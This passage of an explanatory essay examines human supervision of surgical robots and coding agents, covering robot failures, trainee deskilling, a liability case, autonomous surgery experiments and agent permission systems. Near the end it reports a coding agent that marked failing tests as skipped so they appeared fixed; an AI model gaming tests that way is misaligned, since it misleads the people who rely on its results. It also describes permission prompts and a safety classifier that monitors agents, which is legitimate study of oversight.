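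The reduction is large, but Awad is a consultant for Intuitive, and tests on a bench model cannot show whether fewer patients are injured. Less force is not always better, since surgeons need to pull knots firmly. The feedback also does not reproduce texture, so a surgeon cannot use it to feel for a lump as they would with a fingertip.

A surgeon sitting away from the table can also miss things that would be obvious beside it. Matthew Beane's *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020) gives two examples. A robot arm may hit the patient's head, or a technician may be about to swap an instrument, and the surgeon won't know unless someone speaks up. The chance of noticing an error (*d* in the earlier formula) therefore depends partly on the people at the bedside, as it depended on both pilots on Flight 447.

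### When the robot stops

The most important of those people is the bedside assistant, often a trainee, who changes the instruments and sucks away fluid and smoke. If the robot fails, the assistant can reach the patient first.

When the da Vinci detects a serious fault, it halts and displays an error code. The team can clear some faults by restarting the system, but after others it cannot be used for the rest of the operation. Halting is a sensible first response because an instrument does less damage when it stops than when it moves uncontrolled. Unless the patient is bleeding heavily, halting also gives the team time to respond, which a pilot in a stall does not have.

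To remove the robot, the assistant opens any instrument that is gripping tissue, withdraws the instruments and detaches the arms so that the team can move the machine away. Meanwhile the surgeon scrubs and puts on a sterile gown and gloves. The surgeon may then continue with hand-held laparoscopic instruments or convert to open surgery, which means making a larger cut and finishing by hand. If an artery is bleeding, the assistant has to control the bleeding until the surgeon arrives.

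Most conversions have little to do with malfunctions. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with a different robot, the Senhance. The robot malfunctioned in ten of them, but surgeons converted only three, mostly because of difficult anatomy. Robots also don't necessarily make conversion more likely. In a randomised trial of rectal cancer surgery that David Jayne and colleagues published in 2017, surgeons converted 8.1% of robotic operations to open surgery, compared with 12.2% of ordinary laparoscopic ones. The difference could have been due to chance.

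Conversion is still a takeover of the kind Bainbridge worried about. Something has gone wrong, and the surgeon must switch to a method with a different view and different hand movements. Surgeons who learned open surgery first can rely on that training, but those who have done nearly all their operations at a console may have much less open experience to draw on. This difference is hard to measure because conversions are rare.

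### Fourteen years of failure reports

The FDA collects reports of suspected problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to find and sort the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, then checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths and 1,391 of injuries, over about 1.75 million operations. From 2007 on, the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 operations.

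These were the main kinds of malfunction. Some reports fall into more than one row.

| Problem | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Share converted to another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 2.4% |
| Sparks, or damage to an instrument's insulating cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Instruments moving uncommanded or not working | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 8.6% |
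| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 61.6% |
| Loss or blurring of the picture | 275 | 18 | 0 | 52.7% |

System errors and picture problems made up 7% of reports but 59% of conversions. Yet sparks and damaged covers had the highest share of injuries, at about 17%, compared with 4% for system errors. One likely reason is that a surgeon notices at once when the robot stops or the screen goes dark, while current escaping through a hole in an instrument's insulation can burn tissue the surgeon isn't looking at.

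Some injuries had several causes. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot could not recover. The surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of converting to surgery without the robot. The operation became very long, the gas that kept the working space open leaked out, and the patient was hurt. Among the causes, Alemzadeh and colleagues list the faulty part, poor training in handling such failures, and possibly the surgeon's decision.

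The MAUDE reports are an unreliable measure of how often robots fail. Hospitals that published their own records had malfunctions in about 3% of operations on average, more than six times the rate in MAUDE. Manufacturers and distributors submitted 98% of the reports, and mistakes by surgeons are less likely to reach a database about devices. This probably helps explain why 62% of the injury reports up to 2012 involved a malfunction and only 7% involved a mistake by the surgical team. The data also can't show whether robotic surgery is safer than other surgery, because they contain no comparable count for operations without a robot.

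Newer figures do not settle the matter. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review from July 2026, still treats the 2016 study as the most comprehensive source. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 to train software to sort reports, and 46% of them describe harm to a patient. That share is hard to compare with the 14% in the 2016 study because the newer set must be a selection. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted over 5,000 reports in 2013 alone.

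Good results for patients can also hide how hard a team worked to get them. In his 2017 doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, Beane compared operations using well-maintained robots with those using a neglected, unreliable one. Patients did just as well with the unreliable robot because the staff did extra, often unnoticed work to make up for its faults.

### How the trainee became optional

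Trainee surgeons, called residents in the United States, traditionally learn by helping with operations, starting with the easier parts and taking on harder ones as the senior surgeon comes to trust them. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) found that this method worked well for open surgery and badly for robotic surgery. He spent two years comparing the two at five hospitals, then interviewed surgeons and residents at 13 other leading teaching hospitals.

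An open operation usually takes four hands, so the senior surgeon needs the resident. On a da Vinci, one surgeon controls the camera and all the instruments, and the resident either assists at the bedside or watches from a second console. Beane told UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) that residents got ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery than in traditional surgery. As a typical case, he described a four-hour prostate operation in which a resident would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes, or about 6% of the time.

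The practice they did get was also worse. Senior surgeons corrected residents constantly, in front of the whole team, and took back control by tapping a touch screen. A resident who loses control at the console has nothing left to do, whereas one who hands over the scalpel in open surgery still helps by holding tissue aside. One resident, quoted in Beane's *Young surgeons are learning robotic surgery in the shadows* (2018), compared losing control to being "a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap".

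The senior surgeons had good reason to keep control, because they were accountable for the patient on the table and a resident would be slower and make more mistakes. But this was worse for future patients, for whom nobody in the room was accountable. Residents finished their training legally allowed to perform robotic surgery, whether or not they had learned how.

Deskilling can therefore happen even when the machine makes no decisions, as with the da Vinci. The senior surgeon was probably getting more practice than before, but no longer needed the resident's help. Programmers may face a related problem if a coding agent takes over the simple tasks on which beginners learn.

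### The residents who learned anyway

A minority of residents did become competent, and Beane found that they had bent the usual rules of training in three ways.

IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) describes trainees who began to concentrate on robotics in medical school or even earlier, at the expense of everything else. Many spent their spare time practising on simulators and studying recorded operations on YouTube, although their profession valued learning on real cases.

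Others found operations where they could struggle with little supervision. Urology residents, whose teachers had the most experience with robots, rotated into departments where the senior surgeons had less. Those surgeons trusted the residents' training, let them operate and sometimes asked their advice. They were also less able to tell when the work was poor, so they remained accountable for operations they didn't know enough to judge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to prevent a similar problem.

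Beane calls these practices "shadow learning" because residents followed them out of sight, though nobody punished or forbade them. Besides putting patients at risk, the practices gave more console time to residents who were already good, leaving less for those who were struggling. Residents who specialized early also neglected general skills that most of their future jobs would require.

The study explains clearly how residents lost opportunities to practice, but its evidence on the consequences is weaker. It tracked residents' learning but not the outcomes of patients they later treated as qualified surgeons, so it cannot show how many patients were harmed. The successful residents may also have been unusually determined or talented, in which case their tactics might help other residents less.

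### Console time after Beane's study

Adding a second console did not notably increase residents' operating time at the hospitals Beane studied, according to Robohub's *Beyond safety*. It was expected to help because it lets a teacher pass control to a resident without either of them moving.

Later measurements from one hospital are much more encouraging. The da Vinci records who is moving the instruments. In *Active Control Time*, Clanahan, Yee and Awad (2023) used these records from 123 operations in 2020 and 2021 to calculate the trainee's share of the total time that trainee and teacher spent moving instruments. The median share was 3% for first-year residents, 32% for third-years, 42% for fourth-years and 50% for fifth-years. A fellow, a qualified surgeon in further training, reached 61%.

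Fifty per cent is much higher than Beane's 6%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Awad was the teacher in all 123 operations. He had done more than 1,500 robotic operations and regularly gave trainees a console. Most of the operations were repairs of a hernia near the stomach, not prostate operations. In complex cases, the fifth-years' share fell to 36%. Trainees also work more slowly, so in half of the time they probably did less than half of the operation. Another of the three researchers joined Intuitive after the study.

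Even with a single willing teacher, the figure ranged from 28% to 70% across the middle half of the fifth-years' cases. The results show that operating with a robot need not exclude trainees. Together with Beane's findings, they suggest that the second console helps only if the senior surgeon is willing to hand over control.

The second console also weakens the complaint that control disappears all at once. Green, Mahuron and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Robotic Technology Into Resident Training*, interviewed 24 surgeons, some of whom described handing over one, two or three of the robot's arms at a time. A teacher can pause with the instruments still in place and explain the anatomy. But the console also lets a nervous teacher take over instantly, which one surgeon listed as an advantage.

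Green and colleagues also noted that residents have to learn the robot and surgery together, whereas their teachers had already mastered surgery and only had to learn a new tool. Beane found that training programmes had added robotic surgery without adding enough time, so some residents mastered neither the new method nor the old one. If he is right, these residents may also be poorly prepared to convert to open surgery.

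Training programmes have since made one kind of shadow learning official. The residents in Awad's operations had all completed online lessons, bedside training and simulator exercises before operating. *Residents Build Robotic Surgery Skills in Intensive Hands-On Course* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a July 2026 course at the University of Colorado, where 16 residents each spent an eight-hour day practising parts of two robotic operations in pairs. A third-year resident called it some of their most uninterrupted console time so far, and a fifth-year said dedicated console time was hard to get during routine care.

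These comments come from only two residents and appeared on a university's own news page, but they suggest that the shortage Beane described persists. Trainees can learn the pedals and practise stitching on a simulator without endangering anyone. Beane argues that they also need to make mistakes in real work and recover from them. That requires a senior surgeon who watches closely and waits before stepping in.

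### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

Experienced surgeons also have to learn to use the robot, and a lawsuit in Washington State addressed who is responsible when a surgeon starts operating with it too soon. The facts come from Justice Owens's majority opinion in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017).

Scott Bildsten, a urologist, had done between 80 and 100 open prostate removals over 15 years. Intuitive required surgeons to do two operations with its da Vinci robot under an experienced supervisor. Harrison Medical Center, which owned the robot, required no more than that before letting Bildsten use it unsupervised. Two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons needed 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot. Bildsten had done about six open operations a year, and at that rate he would have needed more than 20 years to do that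 many.

On 9 September 2008, he did his first unsupervised robotic operation, on Fred Taylor. Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases, but Taylor's was difficult.

| Intuitive's advice | Taylor's operation |
|---|---|
| Body mass index below 30 | 39 |
| No earlier surgery on the lower abdomen | Three earlier operations |
| Patient tilted steeply, head down | Not tilted steeply, because of his weight |

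During the operation, Bildsten found a tear in the wall of Taylor's rectum. He converted to open surgery, and another surgeon repaired the tear. Taylor suffered kidney and respiratory failure, became incontinent and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued, and his widow, Josette, continued the case. The doctors and the hospital settled for undisclosed amounts (Associated Press, 2017), leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. In 2013 a jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. The appeal concerned whether Intuitive also had to warn the hospital.

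Intuitive relied on the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this rule, a company that sells a drug or medical device does not have to warn each patient if it properly warns the doctor, who understands the risks and can explain them. Intuitive argued that warning Bildsten meant it did not have to warn the hospital either.

In February 2017, the Washington Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and ordered a new trial. The majority reasoned that a doctor passes warnings on to patients but does not do so between the manufacturer and the hospital. The hospital bought the machine and decided who could use it, so it needed to know the risks in order to set its requirements. The majority compared this to aviation, where an airline needs the aircraft manual just as its pilots do.

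This reasoning is persuasive because a beginner will struggle to judge how much practice is enough. Bildsten knew of Intuitive's advice and admitted that Taylor was not an ideal candidate, so he cannot easily claim he lacked knowledge or control. He is therefore a poor example of Elish's moral crumple zone. But the hospital could have required more supervised operations, or a supervisor for high-risk patients, before anyone was hurt.

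The court also made it easier to hold a manufacturer liable for poor warnings. The first jury had considered negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care. The new jury would apply strict liability, under which a company can be liable for inadequate warnings even if it was careful.

The court held that Intuitive could still argue to a jury that Bildsten's own negligence had broken the chain of causation, since he had ignored specific warnings. The Paris appeal court rejected a similar defence over Flight 447. The difference is reasonable, because the Flight 447 crew had lacked suitable training and information.

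In her dissent, Justice Madsen accepts strict liability and agrees that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, Harrison. But she objects that the duty was owed to Harrison, so only Harrison could sue over it. Josette Taylor had already settled her claim about the hospital's decision to let Bildsten operate, and in Madsen's view she was now trying to recover for the same failure from Intuitive. The majority answers that warnings to hospitals exist to protect patients. If only the hospital could sue, a patient harmed by a missing warning would have no claim against the manufacturer for it.

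Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the ruling a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law, but its practical effect may have been smaller than that suggests. Intuitive said it had given the manual and its warnings to the hospital as well (Perriello, 2017, *Washington Supreme Court deals a blow to Intuitive Surgical*). If so, the new jury would have had to decide whether those warnings were adequate and whether better ones would have changed the hospital's requirements.

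It is not clear that any jury ever did. In late 2017, a quarterly report from Intuitive Surgical gave 12 February 2018 as the date of the Taylor retrial and mentioned about 45 other individual lawsuits over the da Vinci, some of them alleging inadequate training. The company's report a year later no longer listed the Taylor case and did not explain why, though a settlement is the most likely reason.

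## Surgical robots that carry out named steps on their own

A surgeon at a da Vinci console controls every movement of the instruments. In 2025 and 2026, two research teams each had a robot perform part of an operation after people specified only the step or phase. This moves surgery from mediated control towards specification. One team worked on gallbladders from dead pigs, the other on live rabbits.

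### Clipping and cutting on a pig's gallbladder

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to clip two small tubes, the duct that drains its bile and the artery that brings its blood, and cut each one between the clips so that neither end leaks. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that did this part of the operation with a da Vinci robot. The system did not separate the gallbladder from the liver or take it out.

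SRT-H combines two models. The first, a planner, takes in the latest camera frames every three seconds and produces an instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also estimates whether something has gone slightly wrong, and if so, it sends a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second model turns the instruction or correction, along with the camera images, into roughly the next two seconds of movement.

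The second model works from ordinary language, so a person can instruct it too. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) gives "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example of a spoken correction. Such corrections let a surgeon fix a small error without taking over the instruments. Because they take a second or two to say, they are better suited to minor problems like a misaligned gripper than to emergencies like a bleeding artery.

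Both models learned by imitating people. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the team recorded about 17 hours of operations on 34 pig gallbladders and split the recordings into roughly 16,000 short labelled sequences. The project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), lists about 18,000 sequences. In some recordings, the operator deliberately began with a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and recovered from it. Axel Krieger, the roboticist whose laboratory built the system, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that foreseeing the robot's mistakes was probably the most complex part.

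The team then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were new to it, all outside the body. It completed all 17 tasks on each one without anyone having to intervene, though people loaded the clips and swapped the tools while the robot paused. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one recorded case, the clip applier had closed in on both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one. In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but it took nearly 41% longer. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so they would have time to step in.

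A 100% success rate over eight operations leaves a lot of room for doubt, because small error rates add up over a long procedure. Suppose each task succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of completing all 17 would be

$$0.99^{17} \approx 84\%$$

and about one operation in six would fail. Yet a robot that unreliable would still have about a 25% chance of completing eight operations in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 successes without a failure.

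The tissue was also easier to operate on than a patient's because it did not bleed or move with breathing, although the robot coped when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, again used artificial models and animal tissue outside the body, but included harder cases, such as gallbladders whose duct and artery had swapped places.

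In patients, one of the worst errors in this operation is cutting the wrong tube. In 2003, Lawrence Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries and attributed 97% of them mainly to misperception. The surgeons had usually cut where they intended to but mistaken one duct for another. A surgeon supervising a robot through the same camera could make the same mistake, and the planner's words would be little help, because "Place second clip on left tube" reads the same whether or not the left tube is the correct one.

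### Appendectomies in live rabbits

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on living animals. The researchers, based mainly at Seoul National University and its hospital, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from four rabbits. An appendix can only be cut off once, so nearly all of these were rehearsals. In the rehearsals, the surgeon pressed the pedal of the electrosurgical tool, which cuts and seals tissue with heat from an electric current, while the current was off.

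The team trained a model on the recordings and used it to control two robot arms. They divided the operation into four phases: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. A separate program was meant to recognise the current phase from the camera image, but its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing at random among four phases. The surgeon therefore set the phase by pressing a key.

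Success depended heavily on receiving the correct phase. In the team's simulator, the robot reached the appendix and safely closed its jaws on it in 81% of attempts when given the correct phase, but in only 25% when a program trained on video supplied the phase.

Five conditions had to hold before the electrosurgical tool would fire. The model's signal had to pass a threshold, the model had to request current twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and an operator's interlock had to allow it. These conditions guarded against a stray signal but did not check what was between the jaws, so keeping the current away from the wrong tissue still depended on the model and the surgeon.

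The robot completed the operation in three of four new rabbits, working for 34, 17 and 15 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the left arm's joints were in an unfavourable position when the surgeon handed over control. (A robot arm can often hold an instrument in the same place with its joints bent in different ways.) A safety program that enforces the joints' limits stopped the arm before the model could act, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

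Yee and colleagues attribute this failure to the arm's controller and not the model. That is a fair assessment of the model, but a hospital would be buying both. The software stopped the arm, so the surgeon did not have to detect the problem, and there was plenty of time to take over. The case also shows that handing work to a machine can fail, just as taking it back can. Before each hand-over, the surgeon checked whether six measurements of the instruments were within the range in the demonstrations. In two of the three successful operations, only four were, and the team went ahead anyway.

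The robot did better than people at keeping its keyhole instruments pivoting at the point where they entered the body. Drifting from that point strains the tissue around it. Under the model's control, the instruments never drifted more than 0.84 mm. They exceeded the 5 mm safety limit that day only while a person was operating the arms remotely.

### What the surgeon can specify, see and stop

| | SRT-H | Rabbit robot |
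|---|---|---|
| Surgeon specifies | The step, plus any spoken commands or corrections | The starting position, then each phase by keypress |
| Machine chooses | The next task, the movements and most corrections | The movements and when to request the current |
| Surgeon sees | The camera picture and the instruction in words | The camera picture |
| Surgeon can stop | All movement, then finish by hand | All movement, or only the current, then finish by hand |

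A stop button is weak protection against a bad cut, because scissors close in a fraction of a second and nobody can undo the cut. A misplaced clip, by comparison, can often be removed. Requiring the surgeon's permission before each cut would be safer. SRT-H already pauses while someone replaces the clip applier with the scissors, which is a convenient time to ask for it.

The keypress in the rabbit study was a workaround, but it may have helped keep the surgeon attentive, because pressing the key at the right moment required following the operation. Casner and Schooler found that pilots' minds wandered much less while they were operating the automation than while nobody was touching it. A working phase-recognition program would remove that reason to pay attention, which could lower the surgeon's chance of noticing an error (*d* in the earlier formula).

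### Levels of autonomy and the robots in hospitals

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues published a widely used scale of surgical autonomy in 2017. It has six levels. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* compares such scales to the one for self-driving cars, which also has six. The levels given for the examples below are approximate, because one machine can have functions at several levels.

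| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's movements | Da Vinci |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon moves the tool and the robot guides or restrains it | Mako, for joint replacement |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task and the robot performs it | TSolution One, for knee replacement; the rabbit robot |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot produces a plan and the surgeon selects or approves it | Some planning functions |
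| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under supervision | None in routine surgery |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot needs no surgeon | None |

SRT-H is harder to assign to a level because a surgeon chooses the step, as at level 2, but the planner then moves from task to task without requiring approval.

Most commercial systems are at level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023, and put 86% at level 1 and 6% at level 3. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Lee's scale has no level 0 and so counts purely teleoperated robots as level 1.

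A few machines do cut on their own in patients. TSolution One, which the FDA cleared for knee replacement in 2019, mills the bone according to a plan the surgeon has approved, and the surgeon can stop the machine. Bone suits this approach because it is rigid and the team can hold it still, so a plan based on an earlier scan stays accurate. Soft tissue stretches and slides when an instrument touches it, so SRT-H has to keep tracking the tissue and correcting its movements.

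In late 2026, soft-tissue surgery on patients still involves far less robot autonomy than the experiments do. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. About 70% of the studies concerned moving the camera. Researchers did most of the testing on artificial models and the rest in simulation or on tissue outside the body. Many studies reported a lower workload for the surgeon, and some found that beginners benefited most.

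Krieger expects robots to take over suction and holding tissue in the next few years, and gallbladder steps much later. The surgeon would always supervise. Krieger argues that leaving parts of an operation to the robot would help tired surgeons late in the day and help hospitals handle a growing number of patients.

### The nearest evidence on skill

No published study has measured surgeons' skill after a robot took over steps they used to perform. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can take over some of the detection by marking suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still does all the manual work of steering the camera and removing the growths.

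Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. The centres had introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI in use | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
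|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive without them.

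The evidence for that explanation is suggestive at best. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier and more tired. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College London, took the result more seriously and argued in a comment published with the study that it should temper enthusiasm for adopting the technology quickly.

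The detection rate with AI in use adds to the uncertainty because it was lower than the doctors' unaided rate a few months before, whereas randomised trials have generally found that AI increases detection. Heavier workloads, different patients, or doctors having begun to look less carefully even with the AI on could explain the gap, which is also small enough to be due to chance. A better test would give AI to a randomly chosen group of doctors and later compare how well they and the other doctors did without it.

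The Polish doctors, who may have lost some skill, still moved the camera themselves throughout. A surgeon who let a robot clip and cut would lose practice with the hands as well as the eyes, and would need both when the robot failed. The effect on trainees could be larger. Beane found that residents lost their turn to operate once one surgeon could control all the instruments, and a robot that did the clipping would take away another part of the operation they learn from.

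### Who would answer for a bad cut

Surgeons are currently responsible for every decision during an operation, according to *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for SAGES, a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. The standard in malpractice law is the skill and care of a reasonably competent colleague. That standard is difficult to apply when few colleagues have supervised a robot that carries out steps on its own. A surgeon might be negligent for following bad advice from an AI system or for ignoring good advice. The American College of Surgeons asks whether the manufacturer, the software, the hospital or the surgeon would be responsible, and notes that no established guidelines exist.

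Hashimoto and colleagues group the risks by whether they come from the AI system, its user or the way an institution deploys it. This is a reasonable starting point for dividing responsibility among the developer, the surgeon and the hospital, because each can prevent different mistakes.

Only the developer can do much about a badly chosen model. In the rabbit study, as the researchers retrained more of the model's vision system, its predictions matched recorded surgery slightly better, with the average error falling from 0.152 to 0.142. But in simulation, the share of attempts in which an instrument strained dangerously at its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A developer who relied on the usual accuracy score would have picked one of the most dangerous versions, and no surgeon could have seen the danger from the score. The white paper warns of the same problem, listing performance measures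 that have little to do with patients' safety.

The surgeon should answer for an error that was visible and slow enough to stop. Hashimoto and colleagues caution that designers of surgical AI assume surgeons will check it critically, but automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, makes surgeons less likely to do so. If the robot cut the wrong tube in under a second, even an attentive surgeon would have had too little control to deserve much blame. Blaming that surgeon anyway would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

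The hospital decides which surgeons may supervise the robot and on which patients, a power that also mattered in *Taylor v. Intuitive*. The white paper recommends that each institution have one central body oversee AI instead of leaving purchases to separate departments. It also advises hospitals to examine the kinds of errors a system makes as well as the number, since AI errors can be less predictable than human ones.

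Patients should know about this division of work before they agree to it. Hashimoto and colleagues want surgeons to explain what the AI does, how they can override it and how much experience they have with it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar question in a 2006 case about Robodoc, a forerunner of TSolution One that milled the thigh bone for hip implants. It held that doctors using a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks. The patient still lost, because the harm was nerve damage, a known risk that the doctors had disclosed.

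Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the two articles cover much of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires. National law and the EU's product liability rules determine who pays for an injury.

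These duties do not yet apply to surgical robots. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into medical devices and other regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains both articles.

Some robots will be exempt for longer. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Retraining could greatly improve a learned system like SRT-H while its arms and console stayed the same, so how long such a system remains exempt will depend largely on whether regulators count retraining as a significant design change.

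## Supervising coding agents: instructions, interruptions and code review

A programmer can use a sentence or two of ordinary language to ask a coding agent for almost anything software can do, whereas a surgeon supervising SRT-H, the robot that clipped pig gallbladders, can ask only for steps it has learned. The coding agent then decides whatever the request didn't specify, often before anyone has looked at its work.

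### One task from request to accepted change

Suppose a programmer at an online shop tells a coding agent, "Make delivery free on orders of £50 or more." The agent is a language model connected to tools for searching and editing files and running commands. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or someone stops it.

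The programmer specifies the task in a request, often together with a file of standing instructions about the project. Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking. For a larger task, the agent may first write a plan for the programmer to approve. It then edits the code and runs tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results for chosen inputs. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that shows which lines were added and removed. In code review, a colleague or another AI system inspects the proposal before the team accepts it.

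| Stage | How an error can enter | How a person can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Written request | It leaves out a rule or an exception | Rereading it, or answering the agent's questions |
| Permissions | They allow more than the task needs | Checking the settings, or reading a prompt before a command runs |
| Plan | The agent misreads the request | Reading the plan before any code changes |
| Edits and tests | The code is wrong, or the tests check the wrong thing | Watching and interrupting, or investigating a failed test |
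| Review | The reviewer accepts a faulty change | Reading the changed lines and trying out the program |

In the shop's case, the agent finds the delivery calculation and writes:

```python
def delivery_charge(basket_total):
    return 0 if basket_total >= 50 else 5
```

It also writes three tests, which check that a £60 order ships free, a £40 order costs £5 to deliver, and an order of exactly £50 ships free. All three pass.

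But the shop also issues vouchers. A customer with a £60 basket and a £20 voucher pays £40 and still gets free delivery, which the shop never intended. The request did not mention vouchers, so the code does what the programmer asked. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the agent based them on the same sentence. A reviewer who compares the code with the request will find that they match. To catch the error, someone has to know about the vouchers and think of them at the right moment. The agent chose between the total before vouchers and the total after them without mentioning it. A programmer writing the line by hand would have had to make that choice, and might then have asked which total the shop wanted.

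Agents also make mistakes that don't stem from the user's instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of a user who asked an agent to make failing tests pass. The agent marked the tests to be skipped, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have thought the problem was solved.

### Approving every command

Until recently, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. This gave users a chance to stop every harmful action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the prompts and warns that people stop paying close attention after enough of them. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

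Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, a decline similar to that in the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited.

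An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

The gap may be overstated, because Anthropic sells the product and the testers had less to lose than programmers whose own files were at risk. But it is so large that these factors are unlikely to explain all of it. Without the classifier, there would also often be no check at all, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

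In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default on most of its plans, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. This small takeover is awkward because the prompts return just when the agent has been attempting something unusual, and the user may not have followed its work for hours.

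The classifier would also have let the voucher mistake through, because free delivery is not a dangerous command.

### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually, but they also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's measurements that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupt in around 9% of the agent's work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

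Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that users move towards Sheridan's supervisory control as they gain experience. But people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users let through.

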